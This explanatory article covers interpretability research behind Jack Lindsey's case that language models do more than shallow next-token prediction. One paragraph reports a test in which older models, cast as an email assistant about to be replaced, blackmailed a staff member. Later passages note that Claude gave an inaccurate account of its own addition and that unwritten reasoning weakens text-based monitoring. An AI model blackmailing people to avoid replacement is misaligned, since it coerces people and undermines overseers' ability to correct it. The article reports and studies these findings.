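# Jack Lindsey's argument that "just next-token prediction" misdescribes language models

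## What does Lindsey say about the claim that models just predict the next token?

Jack Lindsey is a researcher at Anthropic, where he studies what happens inside the company's Claude language models. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and skeptics often say that it "just predicts the next token". Lindsey accepts this as a description of a model's output but rejects the conclusion many people draw from it, that little happens inside the model before it produces each token. He makes his case most fully in *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* (2026), a podcast episode that the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, recorded on April 7, 2026. The host, Brink Lindsey, is his father.

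According to the profile page *Jack Lindsey* from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, Lindsey earned his doctorate at Columbia University's Center for Theoretical Neuroscience. He studied learning, specifically how changes in the strength of connections between neurons change an animal's behavior. He joined Anthropic around 2024 and now leads its "model psych" team, which studies personality traits, emotional reactions, introspection and similar topics in models. He moved partly because language models are easier to study. Researchers can record all of a model's neurons all of the time, but only some of an animal's neurons some of the time.

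### The basic terms

A model reads the sentence "The president in 1950 was Harry Truman" as a sequence of tokens, in this case roughly one per word. In pre-training, the first phase of training, developers feed a network vast amounts of text and have it predict each token from the ones before. Given "The president in 1950 was Harry", it should put a high probability on "Truman" and a low one on "Potter". When it predicts poorly, the training procedure slightly adjusts the strengths of its connections.

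A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. The input goes through a series of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before, and the network ends by giving every possible next token a probability. The software around the network picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of ten tokens takes ten forward passes.

A pre-trained model is good at continuing documents, so it might follow "Who was president in 1950?" with more quiz questions. Someone who types that question wants an answer, and post-training then shapes the model into an assistant that gives one.

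### Three readings of one phrase

Lindsey distinguishes only two senses of the phrase, one true and one false. A finer division is useful because people use the same words for claims about training, output and computation.

The phrase "just next-token prediction" can be a claim about training, output or computation. The claim about training is that developers made the model by rewarding good predictions of the next token. This is correct for pre-training but incomplete for any assistant that has also gone through post-training. The claim about output is that each forward pass ends in probabilities for one next token, which is true, and Lindsey does not dispute it. The claim about computation is that the network gets from the text to those probabilities in a shallow and local way, for example by matching the last few words to similar strings from its training, with no regard for what might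 come later.

The claim about computation is the one that makes language models sound unimpressive, and it does not follow from the other two. For example, training pushes a network to put "95" after "36+59=". A network could do this by memorizing a table of sums or by using the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) considers both possibilities and reports that the model used neither. The model instead used two paths in parallel, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. All three procedures give the same next token, so nobody could tell which one the model used from the training objective or the output.

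Lindsey's evidence is about the computation inside a model. Most of it comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which he and 26 co-authors traced some of the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The results are the team's, though Lindsey is the first author and the phrasing in the podcast is his own. The experiments don't contradict someone who says "it just predicts the next token" and means only the model's training or output.

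### The musician

In the podcast, Brink Lindsey asked his son Jack whether models really just predict the next token. Jack answered that the phrase is true in much the same way as saying a musician is "just playing the next note". That correctly describes each moment of a performance, but it leaves out the thought that goes into which note to play and how to play it, the many hours of practice, and the fact that the musician is already thinking about later notes.

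The comparison with a musician shows that producing tokens one at a time doesn't tell us how far ahead a model is planning. It doesn't show that a model plans as a musician does, since a music box also plays one note at a time and has no phrase in mind. We know that musicians think ahead because they can tell us, and because many of us have played an instrument. To find out whether a model does, somebody has to look inside it. Lindsey next describes a case in which his team did this and found activity representing "rabbit" before the model had begun the line of a rhyming couplet that ends in that word.

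Models of this kind also differ from musicians in a way that helps researchers. A musician keeps an intention in memory from one note to the next, where it is hard to locate. In these models, anything that carries over from one token to the next must be in the text so far or in the network's activity at earlier tokens, which later computation can use. So if a model has a plan, researchers can search for it in those places and alter it.

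### From prediction to looking ahead

Lindsey argues that predicting the next word often forces a model to look ahead. In a rhyming couplet, for example, the second line has to make sense and end on the right sound. A writer who picks each word only to fit the previous one may get almost to the end of the line and find that no sensible word rhymes, so the writer has to think about the ending early.

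Lindsey says this argument is really about writing, and pre-training is not quite writing. During pre-training, the words before each blank are someone else's, so the network can't get stuck because of its own earlier choices. The argument still works with a small change. The human poet had the rhyme in mind while composing the middle of the line, so a network that can guess the rhyme will predict the middle better. Pre-training favors whatever improves prediction, including looking ahead where that helps.

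A network also needs some mathematics to continue a page of algebra, the rules of the programming language to continue a computer program, and the facts to continue a history book. Lindsey says that good prediction requires a "surprisingly sophisticated model of the world". His examples are facts, math, programming languages and grammar, so he seems to mean usable knowledge. He makes no claim here about an inner picture of physical space.

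This argument makes look-ahead plausible, and Lindsey's "often" is suitably cautious. A network might predict quite well with simpler methods, and we can't tell from the training objective alone which methods it learned. Anthropic reports that Lindsey's colleagues, who knew exactly how the model had been trained, set out to show that it did not plan its rhymes. They wrongly expected it to improvise until the last word and then find one that fitted. Since people who understood the training could expect either result, the argument has to rest on the experiments.

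### The evolution analogy

Lindsey made a related point earlier, in a panel discussion with his colleagues Josh Batson and Emmanuel Ameisen that Anthropic published in August 2025. According to *Interpretability*, a machine-made summary of the discussion, he argued that the need to predict the next word shaped the model, but that the model need not think of itself as trying to do that. It may have developed intermediate goals and abstractions of quite different kinds. *How Large Language Models Think*, another summary of the panel, gives an analogy: evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce, yet people do not think about reproduction all day. The analogy is not attributed to a speaker there. It fits Lindsey's point closely, but it may have been made by Batson, who has a background in viral evolution.

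Lindsey and colleagues had already compared training with evolution in the March 2025 paper, to make a point about complexity. They wrote that evolution's simple principles produce intricate mechanisms, and that simple training algorithms likewise seem to produce complex models. The panel's version of the comparison, which is about aims, is bolder.

The analogy with evolution correctly shows that what a process selects for is a poor description of what it produces. Hawks have sharp eyes because sharp eyes helped their ancestors breed, but understanding how the eye works still requires studying the eye. The analogy is weaker as an account of what the product does. A person can live a full life without reproducing, whereas a language model gives probabilities for the next token in every forward pass, so prediction is both what it was trained to do and what it does each time it runs. People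 can also report their aims, to some extent. Whether a model "thinks of itself" as anything is a separate question, and finding that it plans a rhyme doesn't answer it.

Like Lindsey, Astral Codex Ten's 2026 essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* separates what a model learned to do from how it computes, using comparisons with the brain as well as evolution. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and adjusting its connections when it is wrong. If the theory is right, people both learn by prediction and think, so learning by prediction doesn't rule out thinking, though this leaves open what any particular model does.

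### Writing the part of an assistant

Predicting existing text is also only part of how developers make an assistant. Lindsey explains that pre-training gives them a prediction machine, but they want a "digital being" that can converse and carry out tasks, which he calls "a bit different from this pure prediction machine".

Formatting closes part of the gap. The software puts the user's question into a script between a human and an AI assistant and leaves the assistant's next line blank. Given the question about 1950 in this form, a pre-trained model continues the script with what an AI assistant would probably say, which is probably the right answer. Lindsey thinks this alone makes the model an almost decent conversationalist. Post-training then adds much more data about such dialogues, from which the model learns that this particular character is good at math, friendly without being too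 annoying, and unwilling to lie or to help anyone make a bioweapon. Anthropic describes the character it wants in a document it calls a constitution.

Lindsey describes the model as something like an author, and Claude as a character it writes. If someone changes the label in the script from "assistant" to "Joan of Arc", the model will write Joan of Arc, though probably less well, because it has had no special training in the part. Lindsey uses the same comparison to explain some failures. In one Anthropic test, older models played an email assistant that discovers that a man at the company is about to replace it and that he is having an affair. Some of the models blackmailed him. Lindsey's own mental model is that the setup reads like a story in which the AI is bound to go rogue, and the tendency to write a good story overcame the tendency to stay in character.

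"A bit different" seems about right as a description of post-training. Pre-training checks the network against words that somebody wrote, while post-training holds it to a character that its developers chose. But an author who works out what a character would say next is still predicting, in a way, and the model still produces the character's speech token by token. Reinforcement learning differs more from prediction, because the model produces its own answers and training strengthens the ones that score well, with no existing text to predict. Brink Lindsey asked about reinforcement learning, but his son talked about the assistant character instead.

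Claude 3.5 Haiku was a commercial product that had gone through both pre-training and fine-tuning, so finding a plan inside it does not show which phase produced the plan. This complicates the argument that learning to predict text leads to planning. In at least one other case, Lindsey and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had built something new. It was a general representation of harmful requests, apparently assembled from narrower concepts the model had learned in pre-training.

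### The statements in order

The March 2025 paper and its announcement came before the August panel. The paper presented its cases as existence proofs, evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts but not a guarantee that it operates elsewhere. In the announcement, Anthropic went a little further, saying that models produce one word at a time but "may think on much longer horizons to do so".

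In November 2025, Lindsey told Axios (*Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection*, 2025) that the company's most advanced models were starting to be introspective, meaning that they could answer some questions about their own internal states with surprising accuracy. Neither this statement nor his habit of saying that a model "thinks" is a claim that models are conscious. In the 2025 paper, reasoning "in its head" refers to steps that the model takes during the forward pass and does not write out.

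In the April 2026 podcast, Lindsey used the example of a musician and conceded that models do predict tokens, which he has never denied. When he published *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3, 2026, the difference between what a model outputs and how it produces that output had become a practical worry. He wrote that more of the models' thinking now happens without appearing in words, and that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who monitor a model only by reading its text may therefore catch less than they used to.

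## Does a model plan the end of a line before writing it?

In at least some poems, Claude 3.5 Haiku plans the end of a line before writing the line. Lindsey and colleagues found candidate rhymes active inside the model before it wrote the first word of the line, and changing those candidates changed the line. Researchers have since run similar tests on more than twenty open models, which anyone can download. Most of these seem to look back at the word they have to rhyme with instead of planning an ending at the line break.

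### How circuit tracing works

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the usual design for a language model, with two main kinds of layer. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each token separately, using large collections of artificial neurons. Attention layers move information from one token to another.

The neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. The team trained a replacement model that approximates the MLP layers using 30 million features in place of the neurons. Few features are active at any moment, and many of them match something a person can recognize. The researchers label a feature by looking at passages of text that activate it.

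The replacement model only approximates the original, so for each prompt the researchers add a correction for the difference and take the attention patterns (which tokens draw on which) straight from the original. They then calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output, which produces an attribution graph for that prompt. Raw graphs are very complicated, so they delete the parts with little influence and group related features by hand.

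An attribution graph describes the replacement model, and Claude might reach the same answer in another way. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening in Claude. If the graph has "rabbit" features leading to the word "rabbit", then suppressing that pattern of activity in Claude should make the word less likely. They chose their labels and groupings before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. Some of the checks are weaker than they look, because the way the team intervenes guarantees certain effects on other features. The team gives the most weight to the effect on what Claude writes, which the method doesn't guarantee.

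### The carrot and the rabbit

The researchers gave the model "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". If it had improvised, as the team expected, features for the rhyming sound and the subject would have combined to favor "rabbit" only at the last word.

The graph suggested a different process. Features at the word "it" activated features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et", which activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". Both were active at the line break, a separate token, before the model had begun the second line. Links ran from there to features that promote "rabbit" at the end of the line.

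The team then tested whether the position of the intervention mattered. At one token after another, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature found in another poem. The ending changed only when they intervened at the line break. Suppression could hardly have mattered elsewhere, since the "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the line break. But adding "green" elsewhere didn't change the ending either, which suggests that Claude was using only the features at the line break to choose its ending.

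The test on the word "like" is stronger evidence of planning, because an ending could be represented at the line break and have no influence until the last word. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which are normally active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude dropped "like" and wrote that the hunger was "a powerful habit", so the planned ending had affected a word three words before it. The team also had Claude write the whole line 500 times under each intervention, and found that Claude restructured the line to suit the new ending.

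Finally, the team injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended the line on the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," Claude normally writes "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. One line that the team lists as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the idea of the animal as well as the word.

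The 70% figure measures how often Claude followed a plan the researchers had inserted, not how often it forms a plan of its own. The paper addresses the second question only in a footnote, which reports that the team found features for planned words in about half of the poems it investigated. According to the paper, this may be because the replacement model lacked features for some planned words, in which case Claude plans more often than the team could detect, or because Claude does not always plan.

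Lindsey described the rabbit example again in the April 2026 podcast in which he compared models to musicians. He covered the main points, including the second candidate and the effect on "like", but he said that the "neurons" for rabbit were already lighting up, while the paper describes features. That is reasonable shorthand for a general audience, but it makes the observation sound more direct than it was, because it relied on a trained approximation of the model and on labels that people gave the features.

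Lindsey also leaves out a more important qualification, that planning was found in "about half" of the poems. He says that anyone writing a rhyming poem has to think ahead, and that his team has seen models do this "very cleanly". A listener could easily conclude that Claude plans every rhyme. If Claude rhymes without a plan in some of the remaining poems, thinking ahead is useful for rhyming but not necessary.

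### Where the model could keep a plan

A natural objection is that a model has nowhere to keep a plan, because each token comes from a separate forward pass and anything computed in the previous pass would seem to be lost.

Attention keeps a plan formed at the line break available for the rest of the line. When the model is working out the word "like", its attention layers can draw on the activity at every earlier token, including the line break. In models of this kind, the activity at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so later text can't change it. The software usually stores this activity, but recomputing it would give the same result.

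Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, traced this kind of reading in Gemma2 9B, an open model from Google. They altered the planned rhyme at the line break and recorded the output of two attention heads, units within the attention layers. Then they ran the model again without the alteration, replacing only those two heads' outputs with the recorded ones. In four couplets, this reproduced 59% to 93% of the alteration's effect on the model's next choice of words. Both heads attend to the line break and the word before it throughout the second line, but they mostly affect the output near the end of that line.

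Maar and colleagues also consider a related argument by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and others, that a system that spends a fixed time on each token can't do principled reasoning. They reply that the model may still do simpler, rule-of-thumb planning, as people do when they speak. That seems right for rhymes, since choosing an ending and writing towards it takes far less work than solving a hard scheduling problem.

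### Is there a plan at the line break in other models?

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude, and training a replacement model is expensive. Maar and colleagues used a simpler method on 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). To change a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", they averaged the model's activity at one token over lines ending in each sound, then subtracted the "sick" average from the "pain" average. They added 1.5 times the difference to the activity at the same token in a new poem. They repeated this for 20 pairs of sounds, using 85 lines per sound for the averages and 20 others for testing.

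The method changed the rhyme in all 23 models when the researchers applied it to the last word of the first line, but it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B when they applied it to the line break.

Altering the model's activity at the line break is a better test of planning than altering it at the last word of the first line. The model has to rhyme with that word, so altering the activity there effectively changes the task. A model that improvised, looking back at the word only when it needed a rhyme, would respond the same way as one that planned. The line break has no sound of its own, so a model that takes its rhyme from there must have put the information there earlier.

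Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied this difference in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the coming rhyme word from the activity at a single token. In the largest model of each of the three families they tested, the probes did well at the line break. The researchers then substituted the activity at the line break after a line ending in "fear" into a run where the same line ended in "fright", and repeated this with four other pairs of words. Gemma-3-27B switched to the substituted rhyme 67% of the time. None of the other 13 models did so more than 7% of the time.

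Several models had information about the rhyme at the line break, but only one made much use of it. The sample was only five pairs of lines, so the exact rates are rough, but the gap is very wide, and Maar and colleagues also found that Gemma3 27B uses the line break. Lindsey's image of neurons lighting up therefore needs some caution, because activity that matches a word doesn't show that the model uses that activity. This is why the interventions on Claude matter so much.

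Anthropic has since returned to the carrot couplet with a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-authored. The researchers trained one copy of the model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then steered the model with the activity reconstructed from the edited description. The model wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

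This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. The researchers suggest they may have intervened at the wrong layer, that the plan may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction was imperfect. The couplet had also been online since March 2025, so Opus 4.6 may have seen it, including its ending, during training. In that case, "rabbit" at the line break could come partly from memory.

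### Does the ending shape the words before it?

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for planning. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word, which they call forward planning. The representation must also cause the model to write words that lead up to that word, which they call backward planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might represent "Austin" as early as "Texas". But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so the representation probably didn't affect the words before "Austin". Claude's representation of "rabbit" meets both conditions, because it also helped to produce "like".

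Ameisen had also worked on the Claude study. He and Hanna tested five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They first tested a very short plan. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose "a" or "an" to fit the noun that follows. Only the largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Features for words such as "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Switching them off made the model worse at choosing "an", and multiplying their activity by five made it much better.

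In couplets, by contrast, the larger Qwen models showed little sign of a plan when they began the second line. Towards the end of that line, features that detect the approaching end of a line of verse led the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen substituted the sound from another couplet, the 8-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models adopted the new rhyme around 40% of the time. But the words they wrote before the new rhyme made it no easier to reach, so the models showed forward planning with little or no backward planning.

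Maar and colleagues use the same two terms but report backward planning in every model they tested, including Qwen models. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. If the rest of the line had been leading up to the rhyme, the model should choose a word with the right sound more often than chance, and every model did.

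These results may be compatible. A model that selects the rhyme late and then prepares only a short phrase, such as "in the night", could pass the test without having planned the whole line. Hanna and Ameisen found some features of this kind in the 14-billion-parameter model, though only in a small minority of couplets. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism". That may well be true of short-range preparation in the models they tested, but their results don't show that all these models do what Claude did in the carrot couplet.

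The smaller models' plans may also be less specific. They seem to prepare a rhyming sound, while Claude planned particular words. When Maar and colleagues tried to make a model end a line on "light" or "night" in particular, they shifted the probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Changing the rhyming sound was easier.

### Does planning depend on the model or the task?

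Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They count something as a plan only if it encodes a later token and if suppressing it early changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token. Nothing in the model met these criteria. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, so the model had improvised the rhyme.

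The same model does plan in some computer programs. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short programming tasks that it could solve, and classified 13 as planned, 11 as improvised, and 36 as fitting neither label clearly. In one planned case, the program had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair, which the programming language Python numbers as 1. Features for "1" were already active when the model wrote a comma several tokens earlier. When the researchers suppressed them, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

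Hanna and Ameisen think that a model learns to plan for each kind of task separately, if the model is large enough and the task is common and important enough in training. Choosing between "a" and "an" comes up far more often in ordinary text than rhyming couplets do. They add that pre-training may encourage planning only weakly, because the model never has to continue from its own mistakes, and that reinforcement learning may encourage it more strongly.

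The open models also help show whether planning comes from pre-training or later training, which the Claude experiment left unanswered. Before it was trained to follow instructions, Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It often had a plan even when it failed, but the plan was for the wrong token or competed with another. Maar and colleagues could likewise change the rhyme at the line break in the pre-trained versions of Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Learning to predict text can therefore be enough to produce some planning, as Lindsey argues, and later training seems to improve it.

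## Do models use shared concepts and intermediate steps on the way to a word?

A model planning a rhyme prepares for a word several tokens away, but it can also do a lot of computation to choose the next token. On some simple prompts, Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches its answer through concepts that appear in neither the question nor the answer. It uses many of the same concepts in English, French and Chinese. It also relies on shortcuts and remembered facts, and it can be wrong about how it got an answer.

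### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues had Claude complete a sentence with the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Claude answered "big", "grand" and "大". It could have learned separate word pairs for each language, in which case the three prompts would activate few of the same features.

The three attribution graphs were very similar. In each one, features for smallness and for opposites lead to features for largeness, and most of these respond to text in many languages. Other features are specific to the language. For example, some respond to an opening quotation mark in a French text and steer the output towards the French word. So the computation has three parts: an operation (find the opposite), an operand (small), and a language for the answer.

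The team then changed each part separately. To change the operation, they suppressed the features for opposites and added features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt asking for a synonym of "small". Claude gave a suitable synonym in all three languages. To change the operand, they replaced the features for size with features for heat, also taken from an English prompt, and Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the question. Finally, they replaced the features that track the language, and Claude answered the original question in a different language.

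These swaps are convincing because the patterns came from English prompts. If Claude handled French opposites separately from English ones, inserting a "synonym" pattern from an English sentence into a French one should have no useful effect.

For the synonym swap, though, the team added the synonym features at six times their normal activation, and the output changed only once they reached about four times normal. This happened in all three languages, which shows that the features can direct the answer in each, but it is weaker evidence of how much they do at normal strength.

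The feature counts are mixed too. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three graphs after the team deleted the parts with little influence. Claude seems to have much the same concepts active in each language but to rely on them to different degrees. The features for opposites also seem to turn "small" into "large" by changing which earlier tokens the attention layers draw on, but the graphs leave out this important step because the method takes attention patterns as given.

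The team also compared whole paragraphs with their translations, since one pair of words might be a special case. For each layer, they measured what share of the features active in either version were active in both, using unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while the layers near the input and output were much more specific to one language. It was also larger than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. Anthropic says the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high as in the smaller model.

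Two models are weak evidence for a trend. The measure also counts a feature as shared if it is active somewhere in both paragraphs, so it shows that Claude has common concepts across languages, but not that it always uses them in the same way.

### Do models think in English?

The shared concepts could still be English ones that the model translates at the end. Lindsey and colleagues report that researchers disagree about this. Schut and colleagues present evidence that models favor English representations, while Wendler and colleagues argue that the representations are multilingual but closest to English.

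Lindsey and colleagues think that Claude's middle layers use multilingual features, but that English is the default output. The features for saying "large", for example, often have stronger direct links to the English words than to their translations, so an answer in French or Chinese depends more on features specific to that language.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) returned to the question with newer Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, on which Lindsey was the corresponding author. Their new tool, the Jacobian lens, doesn't need a replacement model. At each layer, it lists the words that the model's current activity makes it more likely to say, immediately or later.

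To build the lens, the researchers took 1,000 texts and calculated how a small change in the activity at one layer would alter the activity at the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. These effects form a grid of numbers called a Jacobian matrix. Averaging over the texts gives one matrix, J, for each layer. If h is the layer's activity at some token, J × h estimates what h contributes to the final layer, and the model's output step turns that estimate into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The averaging picks out activity that tends to lead to a word in many contexts rather than just one.

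When the researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, alongside the Chinese answer. It also showed "Chinese". When they swapped the patterns for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). The researchers suggest that the model "in some sense" thinks in English and keeps track of the language it should translate into.

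The swap shows that patterns tied to English words helped produce a Chinese answer. But the lens has to label every pattern with a token from the vocabulary, so even a concept of largeness that belonged to no language would be labeled with a word. If English is the default output, that word would probably be English. The result therefore fits the view of Wendler and colleagues at least as well as the view that the model works in English internally.

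### From Dallas to Austin

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Someone who hadn't memorized the answer would first identify the state as Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. A model might skip both steps if it had seen the sentence, or one like it, often enough to memorize the ending.

In Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct link from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas.

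The team tested the two-step route by suppressing parts of it. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and Claude named other state capitals. When the team suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

They then replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". Claude answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said Dallas. If it had only memorized "Austin" as the ending of this sentence, replacing the Texas features should not have produced the capital of California. Some part of the model must be able to take a state and find its capital. Similar swaps worked with other places, though the replacement features had to be stronger for places that weren't US states.

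The swap doesn't measure how much each route contributes when nobody interferes with the model. Dallas and Austin appear together in a lot of text, so the shortcut may contribute a good deal to the answer. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention the shortcut, and says that Claude combines independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". The paper's version is more accurate, because Claude seems to use both routes. Lindsey's argument requires only that the two-step route exists and affects the answer, which the experiment supports.

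Another possible problem with the swap is that the pattern for California might already contain a little of "Sacramento", so that adding it simply adds the answer. Gurnee and colleagues checked for this kind of error in newer models. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. If the ant pattern had worked by adding some of "6", swapping the animals should have taken effect at the same depth in the network as swapping the numbers. Across their prompts, swapping the intermediate concept typically took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, so the model was using the intermediate concept before it had worked out the answer.

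They tried 50 questions of this kind, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is broader evidence than the Dallas example, which was one prompt on one model.

The model can also use the same internal pattern to answer different questions. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question, which a store of memorized sentences would not do. In the full test, which also covered months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because the model handles small numbers in some other way, or because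 the lens has the wrong patterns for them.

Anthropic obtained these results on its own models, but the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on an open model. His commentary appears in a collection of invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The steps in the Dallas example happen one after another, but Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two paths that run in parallel. On one path, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to features for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer.

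Part of this is memory. Lindsey and colleagues compare the feature that combines 6 and 9 to an entry in the table of one-digit sums that many people know by heart. But Claude seems to have computed the whole sum from smaller facts it remembered rather than looking it up, so showing that a model uses memorized facts doesn't show that it is only reciting.

Claude also uses the same table entry in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One text in the team's data cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and Claude had to predict the year. The journal began in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, here 1995. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active for this prediction too. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Matching the last few words to similar text would not easily explain this, since the citation never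 mentions addition.

The team also asked Claude how it got 95. Claude replied that it added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. That is a correct way to add, but the researchers had seen a different process inside the model. They traced the answer again using the question-and-answer prompt and found the same features as before, so the change in wording doesn't explain the mismatch.

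Lindsey and colleagues think that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations but learned to add through whatever adjustments improved its answers, so the two need not match. The example supports Lindsey's claim that a model computes things internally, but it gives no reason to think the model can accurately describe how it does so. If anything, the skeptics' phrase "just next-token prediction" fits the explanation better than the addition, because the explanation is what a person would be likely to write after that question.

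In newer models, the Jacobian lens can show some of the intermediate results of longer calculations. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. At the last token of the prompt, the lens showed 21, then 42 in later layers, and 49 near the end. The model wrote only "49", so it carried out several steps in order within a single forward pass.

### What the model can do without these concepts

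Gurnee and colleagues use the term "workspace" for the set of concepts that the lens picks out. The term comes from global workspace theory, the idea that the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences. The workspace typically has around 25 active patterns at a time and accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, so most of that activity happens outside it.

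The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it continued in fluent Spanish.

They found something similar with line length. When the model continued a passage with regular line breaks, it broke lines in about the right place, and no numbers appeared in the lens. When they asked the model how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap didn't change where the model broke its lines. So the model can use information in one form but need it in another form to report it. This might also be related to Claude's wrong account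 of 36+59, but that is a guess.

To test how much the model depends on the workspace overall, the researchers removed the ten most active workspace patterns at each token, except those for words the model was already about to say. In the heaviest version of this removal, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and on judging a text's sentiment hardly changed, and predictions in ordinary text worsened much less than answers to two-step questions.

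This result counts against the view that every word a model writes has a chain of reasoning behind it, because a model can fluently predict a lot of text without these unspoken concepts. But the rest of its processing needn't be shallow. For example, to break a line in the right place, the model has to keep track of a length that the text never states.

Gurnee and colleagues found the workspace in a model that had only been through pre-training, so learning to predict text is enough to produce it. Post-training seems to change what it contains. In one test, a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and said that the pain was gone. While the post-trained model processed this sentence, its workspace contained "unsafe" and "dangerous". The pre-trained model's workspace contained "pain", "now" and "feels", whether or not the dose was dangerous.

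### Reasoning that the model does not write out

A model can also write down its intermediate steps before it answers, in what researchers call a chain of thought. When Gurnee and colleagues removed workspace patterns from a model solving math word problems, the removal did much less damage if the model wrote out its steps than if it answered directly. They think the written steps do work that the workspace would otherwise have to do.

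Recent models seem to be getting better at unwritten reasoning. In December 2026, Lindsey singled out Claude Mythos 5.2 for this skill, which far exceeds that of earlier Claude models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the two as versions of one underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to all users. Lindsey also noted a related change at OpenAI, which has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

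Lindsey gives this as one reason for his team to work on monitoring the activity inside models. The Jacobian lens is one way to do that. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the model's activity at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate matrix for each cluster, and mostly ignores the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, the new version found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original did, though they describe the work as preliminary.

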